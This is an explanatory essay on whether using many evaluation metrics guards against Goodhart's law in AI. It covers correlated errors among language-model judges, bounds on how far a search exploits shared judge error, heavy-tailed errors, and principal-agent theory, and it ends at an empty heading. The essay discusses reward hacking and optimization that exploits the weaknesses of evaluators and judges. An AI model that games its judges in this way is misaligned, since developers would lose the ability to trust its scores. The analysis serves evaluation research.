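# Does reporting many evaluation metrics guard against overoptimization?

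## Why are many metrics thought to be safer than one?

AI developers describe their systems largely with numbers, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, the rate at which it refuses dangerous requests, and how often people prefer its replies to a rival's. A metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into such a number. Developers train models on metrics, use them to choose among models, and publish them as evidence of what a model can do. Much of what AI researchers believe about metrics comes from hospitals, schools, banks and law firms, which have used them for longer. One lesson from these institutions is that people whose pay or standing depends on a single number find ways to raise it, so the usual advice is to use several metrics.

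In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, and they failed in a typical way. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts Bevan and Hood's findings on how hospitals responded. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but in a survey of patients, only 69% reported waiting less than four hours.

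Waiting time was a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for the prompt and adequate treatment that the health service cared about. Gaming means raising a score in ways that don't improve the quality it stands for, and the stretchers in the hallway are a clear case. Overoptimization is a broader term for pursuing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the quality behind it stalls or falls, and it doesn't require bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the word wherever someone uses a metric past the point where further optimization is ineffective or harmful. An honest recruiter who picks the top scorer from a thousand applicants can reach that point too.

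The gap between a proxy and what it stands for is often hard to see. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study of medical records in which accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of a future stroke. None of these makes medical sense as a cause. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given a billing code for stroke, not who had actually had one, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns of the same mistake in AI testing, where an evaluator who confuses the metric with the criterion behind it can no longer judge whether the metric is appropriate.

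Machine learning makes all this more pressing, because training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function, a formula for how badly the network is doing. The measure is therefore the target by definition, as Thomas and Uminsky point out.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In the early 1970s several central banks looked for monetary quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

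Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four of the mechanisms that sentence covers. In their model, the true goal, G, can't be observed directly, but a proxy, M, can. A decision-maker keeps only the options whose M exceeds a threshold.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high proxy score usually reflects both high quality and luck. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance across models, a model that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. Manheim (2023) notes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that height correlates with basketball skill, yet the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable for any inexact metric.

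In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low when the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself changes the relationship, as when a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site many windmills, which then change the wind. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began to breed cobras.

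Manheim and Garrabrant consider a single metric for simplicity, and note in a footnote that using several "follows similar dynamics". Their taxonomy does not exempt sets of metrics from Goodhart's law. Using several metrics may still weaken each form of the law, but the condition differs for each form. Averaging metrics reduces noise if the noise in each is unrelated to the noise in the others. Additional gauges help in a storm if they do not all fail at the same wind speed. A second bounty deters cobra breeders only if they cannot also earn it by breeding cobras.

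### Where the advice comes from

The version that AI researchers quote comes from *The five traps of performance measurement*, a Harvard Business Review article by Likierman (2009), then dean of London Business School. Likierman tells executives to diversify their metrics because it is "a lot harder to game several of them at once", though he does not think gaming can be prevented altogether. He recommends metrics from varying sources, such as colleagues, bosses and customers, and with varying time frames. The Japanese company SoftBank, for instance, judged its established businesses on current income and cash flow, its emerging ones on sales and marketing figures, and its longer-term bets on whether they reached milestones set in advance.

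His main example is the law firm Clifford Chance. In 2002 a group of associates, the firm's salaried lawyers, wrote a memo in the New York office, and it soon leaked. The Lawyer reported their complaint that a target of 2,420 billable hours a year was high enough to tempt people to pad clients' bills. The firm then replaced the target with seven criteria: quality of work, service to clients, integrity, respect and mentoring, support for diversity, contribution to the community, and contribution to the firm as a whole.

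Likierman gives no figures on what happened next. MacCallum, in *Clifford Chance bins billing targets in bid to boost lawyers*, also described the seven criteria as qualitative. They are headings under which partners form a judgment, so the firm had not replaced one number with seven. Even a clear success would therefore have been stronger evidence for using judgment instead of counting than for using many metrics instead of one. The firm said it wanted to improve morale and give clients more confidence, and its spokesman would not comment on whether the memo had prompted the change.

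In the United States, a similar scheme was in place two decades later. Above the Law (2024), a legal news site, listed the firm's American bonuses as having no minimum hours and depending on overall performance, quality of work, contributions to the firm, teamwork and pro bono work. In London, however, too few hours could still rule out a bonus. The Lawyer's *CC review gifts associates with bonus hike* reported that associates there had to satisfy three criteria, one of which was billing at least 95% of a 1,700-hour target. London dropped the fixed target in 2010, though a spokesperson quoted in Above the Law's *Associate Bonus Watch 2009* (2010) said that hours remained important.

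Clifford Chance's managing partner acknowledged that although the firm had always encouraged a broad range of activities, "the perceived emphasis has remained on utilisation", meaning billable hours as a share of the hours available (Clifford Chance, 2019). The firm announced a year-long trial in Dubai and Abu Dhabi to "break the dominance of that single metric". It does not appear to have published the outcome. None of these accounts establishes whether lawyers padded fewer bills under the seven criteria, which we would need to know to use the case as evidence.

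Thomas and Uminsky applied the advice to AI. They recommend using a "slate of metrics" together with qualitative accounts and the involvement of the people a system will affect, and they advise against reducing the slate to a single score. They suggest judging diversity at a technology company by promotion, retention, share ownership and the number of harassment victims bound by non-disclosure agreements, as well as by hiring rates. They give extensive evidence that single metrics go wrong. At the bank Wells Fargo, for example, pressure to sell each customer more products led staff to open 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. They offer much less evidence that a slate reduces gaming, relying on Likierman's passage about Clifford Chance and his SoftBank example.

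Manheim is more cautious and explains more of the reasoning. He lists diversification, or using several metrics, as one design strategy alongside secrecy, randomization, human judgment, setting a minimum standard instead of a quantity to maximize, and giving up measurement where it does more harm than good. Its two main benefits, in his view, are that several measures together can approximate a goal that none of them captures alone, and that they reduce the neglect of whatever had gone unmeasured. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, for example, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Different metrics also tend to require different behaviour, so improving one can conflict with improving another, which makes gaming harder. But designers must check each new measure for ways to game it, and metrics that people can exploit in the same way add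 little. Testing pupils in more subjects, for instance, does nothing about pupils who cheat on tests. Manheim's article is a perspective piece, so it supports these claims with arguments and illustrations, not trial results.

Advice to use many metrics is now routine in AI. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts metric diversity first among its defences against Goodhart's law, because "a model that games one metric will likely not game all simultaneously". Partly for similar reasons, academic groups have built suites of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), of which Stanford University's HELM is the best known. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk systems, goes further and requires systems to meet a threshold on each dimension, so that high accuracy cannot compensate for weak human control. An advantage of thresholds is that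 nobody gains by exceeding them, but they can still become targets. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) cites the observation that after regulators capped flight crews' duty hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

### What the advice claims, and for which use

The advice to use many metrics combines several claims, and one can be true without the others. Likierman claims that a trick that raises one score will seldom raise the others. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the tricks available. A chatbot that learns to write longer answers may score higher with a judge of helpfulness and lower with a judge of concision. But if both judges favor confident prose, bluffing will raise both scores.

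Another argument is that several metrics expose trade-offs. A reader who sees accuracy, cost and the rate of harmful answers side by side can notice when a gain on one came with a loss on another. This can be valuable even when every metric is easy to game, but only if the numbers stay separate. Combining them can change which option looks better. Manheim cites an analysis of school results in which the ranking changed markedly after accounting for the size of each group of pupils, and places with poor overall averages turned out to serve every group better.

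The remaining claim is that several imperfect metrics together measure a quality more accurately than one. With English waiting times, for example, the patient survey revealed a gap that the official figures alone could not. The claim also has statistical support. In the example of equal noise, a score 3 points above average on one metric indicated a true advantage of 1.5 points. The same score, averaged over four such metrics, indicates an advantage of 2.4 points if their errors are independent.

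The opposing claim is that more metrics mean more results to choose from. For example, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) notes that more than 70 fairness metrics exist, reflecting different views of what fairness is. A developer who computes many of them and then decides which to mention has a good chance of finding one that makes the product look good. Managers with discretion over criteria can be selective in the same way. In 2008, anonymous associates in Clifford Chance's New York office complained to Above the Law that management was inventing reasons to withhold bonuses, in one case that some partners found a man insufficiently friendly (*An Update on Clifford Chance*, 2008). The firm disputed this and said that the great majority had received full bonuses. Anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but Manheim warns more generally that managers who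 can apply metrics selectively may use them as "a mask for justifying decisions made on a different basis".

The claim about gaming and the claim about choice can both be true. Adding metrics constrains the party being measured and gives more freedom to the party that decides which measurements count. In a law firm these are different people, but an AI developer that tests its own model and publishes the results plays both roles.

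The risk of overoptimization therefore depends largely on how the metrics are used. A training target comes under heavy, sustained optimization pressure, because training makes many small adjustments to the model to improve its score. This may produce behaviour that the metric's designers did not foresee. Choosing among finished models applies less pressure, because the candidates are few and no longer changing. The main worry is noise, since the top scorer has probably also been lucky. Publishing a report does not change the finished model, and the risk comes from the developer's choice of which results to compute, print and leave out. However, a metric that every rival reports will in time influence how the next model is trained.

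*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, lists ways a benchmark score can fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Some are training problems, such as using data that contains the test items or tuning a model to its raters' preferences. Selective reporting happens later, when results are published. Fixing one kind of problem may not fix the other. A developer who trains against ten metrics instead of one may get a better model but can still publish only the best three results.

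A metric can also lose its value as a check as soon as a developer uses it to train models or choose between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping some metrics out of both training and model selection. These held-out metrics can reveal overoptimization because the developer has not yet optimized against them. A developer with ten metrics can train on all ten, or train on six and reserve four as a check. Both options follow the advice to use many metrics, so that advice does not determine which is safer.

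## How much protection do metrics add when they make the same mistakes?

In the earlier example of equal noise, averaging four metrics instead of using one raised the expected true advantage from 1.5 to 2.4 points. That calculation assumed the metrics' errors were independent, but in AI evaluation they often are not. Two tests can contain the same faulty question, and two AI judges can learn the same misconception from the same web pages. A mistake that several metrics or judges make on the same outputs is a shared error, and averaging does not remove it.

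### The effective number of metrics

Suppose that J metrics all try to measure the same quality, and that each has a random error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error). Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two metrics, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J−1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing the sum of the errors by J to get their mean divides the variance by J²:

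variance of the mean error = (Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

As J grows, the first term in the last bracket approaches zero and the second approaches ρ. If ρ is positive, adding more metrics therefore cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of metrics, which is how many metrics with independent errors would be as reliable as the correlated ones in use:

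effective number = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, ten metrics count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as 2.0, which is about the limit, 1/ρ. In the earlier example, four metrics with this correlation would indicate a true advantage of 1.8 points instead of 2.4, and adding more could raise that only to 2.0. If ρ were 0.1, ten metrics would count as 5.3, more than any number of metrics with ρ = 0.5.

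The formula assumes that the metrics are equally noisy and measure the same target. If one metric is much better than the rest, averaging them can be worse than using that metric alone. The formula also leaves out constant bias, but adding the same amount to every candidate's score does not change which candidate wins.

### Why agreement among judges proves little

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to score or compare other models' answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows why checking a panel of judges by measuring how much they disagree misses the most important errors.

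We can model each judge's error as the sum of a part c, which all J judges share, and a part u, which is specific to that judge. If these parts are all independent, the error of the panel's mean score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The judges' disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between their scores and the panel's mean, has an expected value of Var(u)(J−1)/J. It does not depend on c, because c shifts every score and the mean by the same amount.

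For example, suppose there are two panels of five judges, and each judge's error has a variance of 1. In the first panel, the judges share 0.9 of that variance, so their expected disagreement is 0.08 and the error in their average score has a variance of 0.92. In the second, they share only 0.1, so the expected disagreement is 0.72 and the variance is 0.28. The second panel's judges disagree nine times as much, and their average score has less than a third of the error variance.

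More elaborate analysis of the scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives confident answers 2 extra points. Unbiased judges would give the same scores if confident answers really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and call it an identification limit. Adding any pattern to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no statistic that uses only the scores can tell the two cases apart. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a human check, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

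The outside evidence also needs to be accurate. If developers measure the judges against a noisy reference, its noise enters every judge's estimated error and can't be distinguished from a mistake they all share. Two references would solve this if their errors were independent of each other and of the judges' errors, but such pairs are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models as references, the models' rank correlation was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

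### How far a search can exploit the remaining error

Shared error does more harm when someone searches for high scores. Suppose that a system generates K answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, this score overstates the answer's quality by at most

b + √(2v log K)

where b is the judges' average offset on that prompt, log is the natural logarithm and v describes the spread of the mean error. If the errors are normally distributed, v is simply σ² divided by the effective number of judges.

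With σ = 1, no offset and 100 candidates, the bound is 3.0 for one judge, 1.0 for ten independent judges and 2.3 for ten judges with ρ = 0.5. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 multiplies each bound by only 1.4, because the logarithm of the number of candidates doubles and the bound grows with its square root. The quality lost by not picking the truly best candidate has a similar bound, twice as large and without the offset.

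The proof assumes that each candidate's errors average zero once the offset is removed, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The candidates need not be independent. The search may adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet these conditions given everything observed so far. The conditions would fail if the search had started favoring traits the judges overrate, and they can also fail when a model is trained against the judges.

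The bound is also loose. In simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the risk grows than for predicting its size.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's two audits of real models, panels of up to four judge models chose among 32 answers from a small language model, and a judge from another model family stood in for true quality on 200 test prompts. The four judges came from three families but counted as only about 1.5 independent judges. Moving from one judge to four reduced how much the panel's scores overstated quality, from 1.19 to 0.80 standardized points for one answer-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, so the panel's choices improved only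 a little. Since the audit tried only one panel of four, the particular judges may explain part of the difference.

The other audit avoided this problem by testing all 31 panels that could be formed from five judges, using school mathematics problems with known answers. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It succeeded on only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. The model writing the answers was weak and solved only 3% of items, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. None of the more sophisticated ways of combining scores did detectably better than the plain average.

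Afrin and Shihab tried to derive a guarantee for this task from their theory, but it was too wide to be informative. They had 80 pairs of answers for estimating the error, and by their estimate a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

### How correlated the errors of language models are

When two language models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random. These are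 agreement rates, so they cannot be used as ρ in the formula.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after they controlled for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as capability increased, in a study of 130 models that compared only models from different developers.

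A judge model tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model, made by Meta, correct on 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

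Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between judges directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges. On this task and three others, the usual alternatives to a majority vote closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' accuracy and that expected of independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

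Other studies allow the same calculation. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better. It tested five small open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt, and three leading commercial models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

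| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, commercial models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Using models from different companies helps only partly. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. Asking one model repeatedly is worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries that use a single Qwen3 model, so even an unlimited number of these votes would count as hardly more than one.

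Mixing strong and weak judges added more independent information. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading commercial models and open-weight ones. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. These figures don't measure accuracy, however. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel, because the weaker judges made more mistakes. On a second dataset, where the commercial models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

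The same distinction helps explain why studies disagree about whether panels are worth using. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset, by as much as 6.5 percentage points, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. A developer who knows which judge is best may do better using it alone. But identifying the best judge requires trusted answers to check the judges against, and without them a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad judge.

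Ignoring shared errors also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. For one category of questions, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated each of the ten judges' votes as separate evidence, but in 52% when they treated each question as one observation.

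The average correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes are concentrated in a small group of judges, this average can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable.

Some of the measured correlation may come from bad reference answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a widely used test that all 37 models got "wrong", and attributes some of the agreement to flaws in the test. Kohli's comparison with people has the opposite problem. Panels of ten human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, but the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made could not count as an error. The comparison therefore favours people, although they may well be more independent than language models.

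### Do contradictory metrics resist gaming better?

If similar metrics add little, developers could choose metrics that conflict. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, defend metrics that are theoretically inconsistent, meaning that no model can satisfy all of them except in special cases. Fairness metrics are the standard example. Suppose a model predicts which borrowers will default, and half of one group and a fifth of another do. In both groups, the model catches 80% of defaulters, and 80% of its warnings are correct. It must then wrongly flag 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group but only 5% in the second, so the false alarm rates can't also be equal.

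Dai and Xiao would keep all three measures, partly because each definition reflects values that some people hold and captures something the other definitions miss. They also argue that conflicting objectives protect against Goodhart's law, because a model trained on them cannot be optimized for one without limit, and a shortcut that raises one score will often lower another. They cite a medical imaging study in which adding a privacy objective, which limits how much a model can memorize, reduced performance by 2% on data from the original hospital but improved it by 5% at other hospitals.

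The variance formula depends on the correlation between errors, and contradictory metrics can have highly correlated errors. For example, the three fairness measures all rely on the same record of who defaulted. If the bank recorded defaults less carefully for one group, the mistakes would affect all three. By contrast, two thermometers in different places measure consistent quantities but may have independent errors.

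Conflict between metrics helps most when their errors run in opposite directions. If one judge overrates long answers and another underrates them, their average may be nearly unbiased. In the formula, two metrics whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 count as four metrics with uncorrelated errors. This benefit is hard to extend to a large set because the errors of more than two metrics cannot all be opposites of one another. The average correlation between the errors of J metrics cannot fall below −1/(J−1), which is −1 for two metrics but only −0.11 for ten.

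Some of Dai and Xiao's evidence points the other way. They cite better results from PCGrad, a training method that reduces conflict between objectives, which suggests that the conflict was harmful. They also cite tests on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying supposedly incompatible fairness measures once the researchers allowed small deviations, so the conflict may restrain an optimizer less than the theory implies.

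Dai and Xiao consider the objection that diversity, rather than inconsistency, helps a set of metrics represent many values. They accept that the two are logically distinct, but reply that diverse metrics will almost always be inconsistent in practice. The distinction also applies to gaming. Inconsistency may be a sign that metrics have different weaknesses, but a developer would still have to check whether they do.

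### Rare but very large errors

Variance describes the typical size of an error, but a search for the highest score tends to find the largest errors. How common these are depends on the tail of the error's distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a proxy as the true goal plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as selection on the proxy becomes stricter, although the proxy gradually becomes less informative among the remaining options. If instead the goal has a maximum and the error follows a power law, which makes very large errors much more common, the goal improves at first but eventually falls back to the level that random choice would give.

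Averaging does not change this pattern. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme, not that both are fairly large. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. The average of ten independent errors then exceeds a large x mainly when one of them exceeds 10x, which is about a hundred times less likely than any given error exceeding x. Averaging therefore helps, but searching through a hundred times as many candidates cancels the benefit.

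The square-root bound does not apply to such errors. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates would multiply the typical largest error by about 4.6, compared with at most 1.4 when the bound applies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average is as heavy-tailed as its most heavy-tailed metric. Adding one badly exploitable metric to nine sound ones can therefore make the combined score less safe under strong optimization. They suggest using robust statistics instead. The simplest example is the median, which hardly moves when one score out of ten is absurdly high. But the median gives no protection when most of the metrics are wrong together. *RoPoLL* (2026), which uses a multidimensional version of the median to combine judges' scores, found less benefit over a plain average on the dataset where its 13 judges were most correlated.

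The error may also depend on the goal. For instance, the worst articles might have the most misleading click counts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. Strict selection on the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum. In the paper's example, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so knowing the tail alone is not enough to predict the damage. The paper leaves how to combine several such proxies to future work. Developers would also struggle to tell which case they are in, because measuring the error requires knowing the true goal, and the extreme errors that matter most rarely appear in a small sample.

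## What happens to the qualities that no metric covers?

A set of metrics can be free of shared errors and still leave out a quality. A developer might measure a chatbot's accuracy and speed perfectly but not measure whether it flatters people. Better judges and more careful averaging do not help, because none of the scores is wrong. The effect on the unmeasured quality depends on whether improving the measured ones uses up something it needs, such as staff time, training data or model capacity.

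### Why rewarding one task can harm another

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested, and preferred a fixed salary.

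In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The bonus makes the worker try harder, but it also changes how the worker divides time among tasks. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate for the first task is

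α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the measurement noise.

C₁₂ matters most here. If measurement is perfect, so that σ² is zero, and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the formula for the best bonus rate reduces to 1 − C₁₂. When the tasks do not affect each other, the best rate is 1, which pays the worker the full value of the first task. When they compete for the worker's energy and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. When teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. When the worker cares only about the total number of hours, C₁₂ is 1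 and the best rate is zero, even though the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. A homeowner has no good measure of a builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, any bonus for speed is worse than none. They assume in the proof that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed price and divide it as the homeowner asks. With a bonus for speed, the builder puts all of that effort into speed.

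Some evidence from business fits the model. Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because the long-term value of a restaurant is hard to measure. Franchisees look after that value because it belongs to them, but managers with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

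The model gives a reason to add metrics. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it, so a good metric for a neglected task also allows stronger rewards for the others. But if an important task remains impossible to measure, the employer should reduce the rewards for the measured ones. The employer could also split the job, so that one teacher covers the basic skills in the tests and another covers higher-level thinking.

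### Measuring two qualities out of three

To see how much added metrics can help, suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide among a model's accuracy, speed and honesty. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, so early units do more good than later ones. The model's true value is the sum of the three, but the developer works only on the qualities that the metrics cover.

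If the developer measures accuracy alone, accuracy gets all ten units and the true total is √10, or 3.16. With metrics for accuracy and speed, each gets five units and the total is 4.47. With a third metric for honesty, the total is 5.48. Each new metric raises the total, but honesty gets nothing until it has its own metric.

Whether optimizing for two metrics is an improvement depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. It gives a total 41% higher than optimizing for accuracy alone. But a developer who had previously divided effort evenly, perhaps out of professional pride, started with a total of 5.48 and would lose 18% of it by switching to the two metrics. The total for the two measured qualities would rise from 3.65 to 4.47, so a report on those metrics would show a 22% improvement.

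If the developer instead starts with two units of effort each on accuracy and speed and six on honesty, the true total is 5.28. Moving effort from honesty to the measured qualities first raises the true total to 5.48 and then lowers it to 4.47, while the measured score rises throughout. Stopping early would have been better than optimizing fully, but the accuracy and speed scores don't show when to stop.

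When there are many qualities, a high total can hide serious neglect. If metrics cover J of L qualities, the developer achieves √(J/L) of the best possible total, or 95% when 90 out of 100 are measured, but the other ten get no effort. This may be tolerable if strength in one quality makes up for weakness in another, as it does in a sum. It would be dangerous if one of the ten were the ability to shut the system down reliably. If the model's value were the product of its qualities instead of their sum, neglecting even one would make it worthless.

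### When omissions become very costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the problem more generally. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and benefits when any of them increases, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives an AI system a proxy based on only some of these attributes, and the system increases the proxy as far as it can.

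The first proof shows that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so that state would not be final. The argument applies whether the proxy omits one attribute or many.

An omitted attribute's minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization must eventually leave the person badly off. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, which here means bounded and including its edges. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimization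 will push the person down to that level or below it if the attribute's minimum is low enough. Without the first condition, this guarantee does not hold for every incomplete proxy.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute, relative to the resources the increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity steadily falls toward zero as the attribute grows, total utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and a further increase always uses at least some fixed amount of resources per unit.

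They illustrate the problem with a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of accuracy, speed and honesty, but with four qualities and 100 units of effort. An even split gives a utility of 20, while fully optimizing any two qualities gives 14.1 if the other two can't fall below zero. In their simulation, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two qualities the designer chose to optimize.

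In both examples, the floor of zero limits the damage. Some real harms, such as a leak of private data, could be much worse. But the theorem describes unlimited optimization, and real developers may stop early. The assumption that attributes always compete for resources also rules out improvements that benefit several at once.

One remedy is to prevent the system from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably designed proxy is then a real gain, but a large and partly unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly as conditions change.

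Changing which attributes the proxy covers, while holding the others fixed, can lead to the best outcome even if the proxy never covers more than two at a time. Suppose the developer starts with eight units of effort on accuracy and one each on speed and honesty, and the total value is the sum of the square roots of these efforts, or 4.83. Rebalancing accuracy and speed raises the total to 5.24. Rebalancing accuracy and honesty then raises it to 5.44, and further rounds approach the maximum of 5.48. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works under diminishing returns if each proxy consists of the most and least sensitive attributes at that moment. But someone must still know which quality is most neglected, and the metrics in use may not show which one it is.

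### Can secret tests encourage broader effort?

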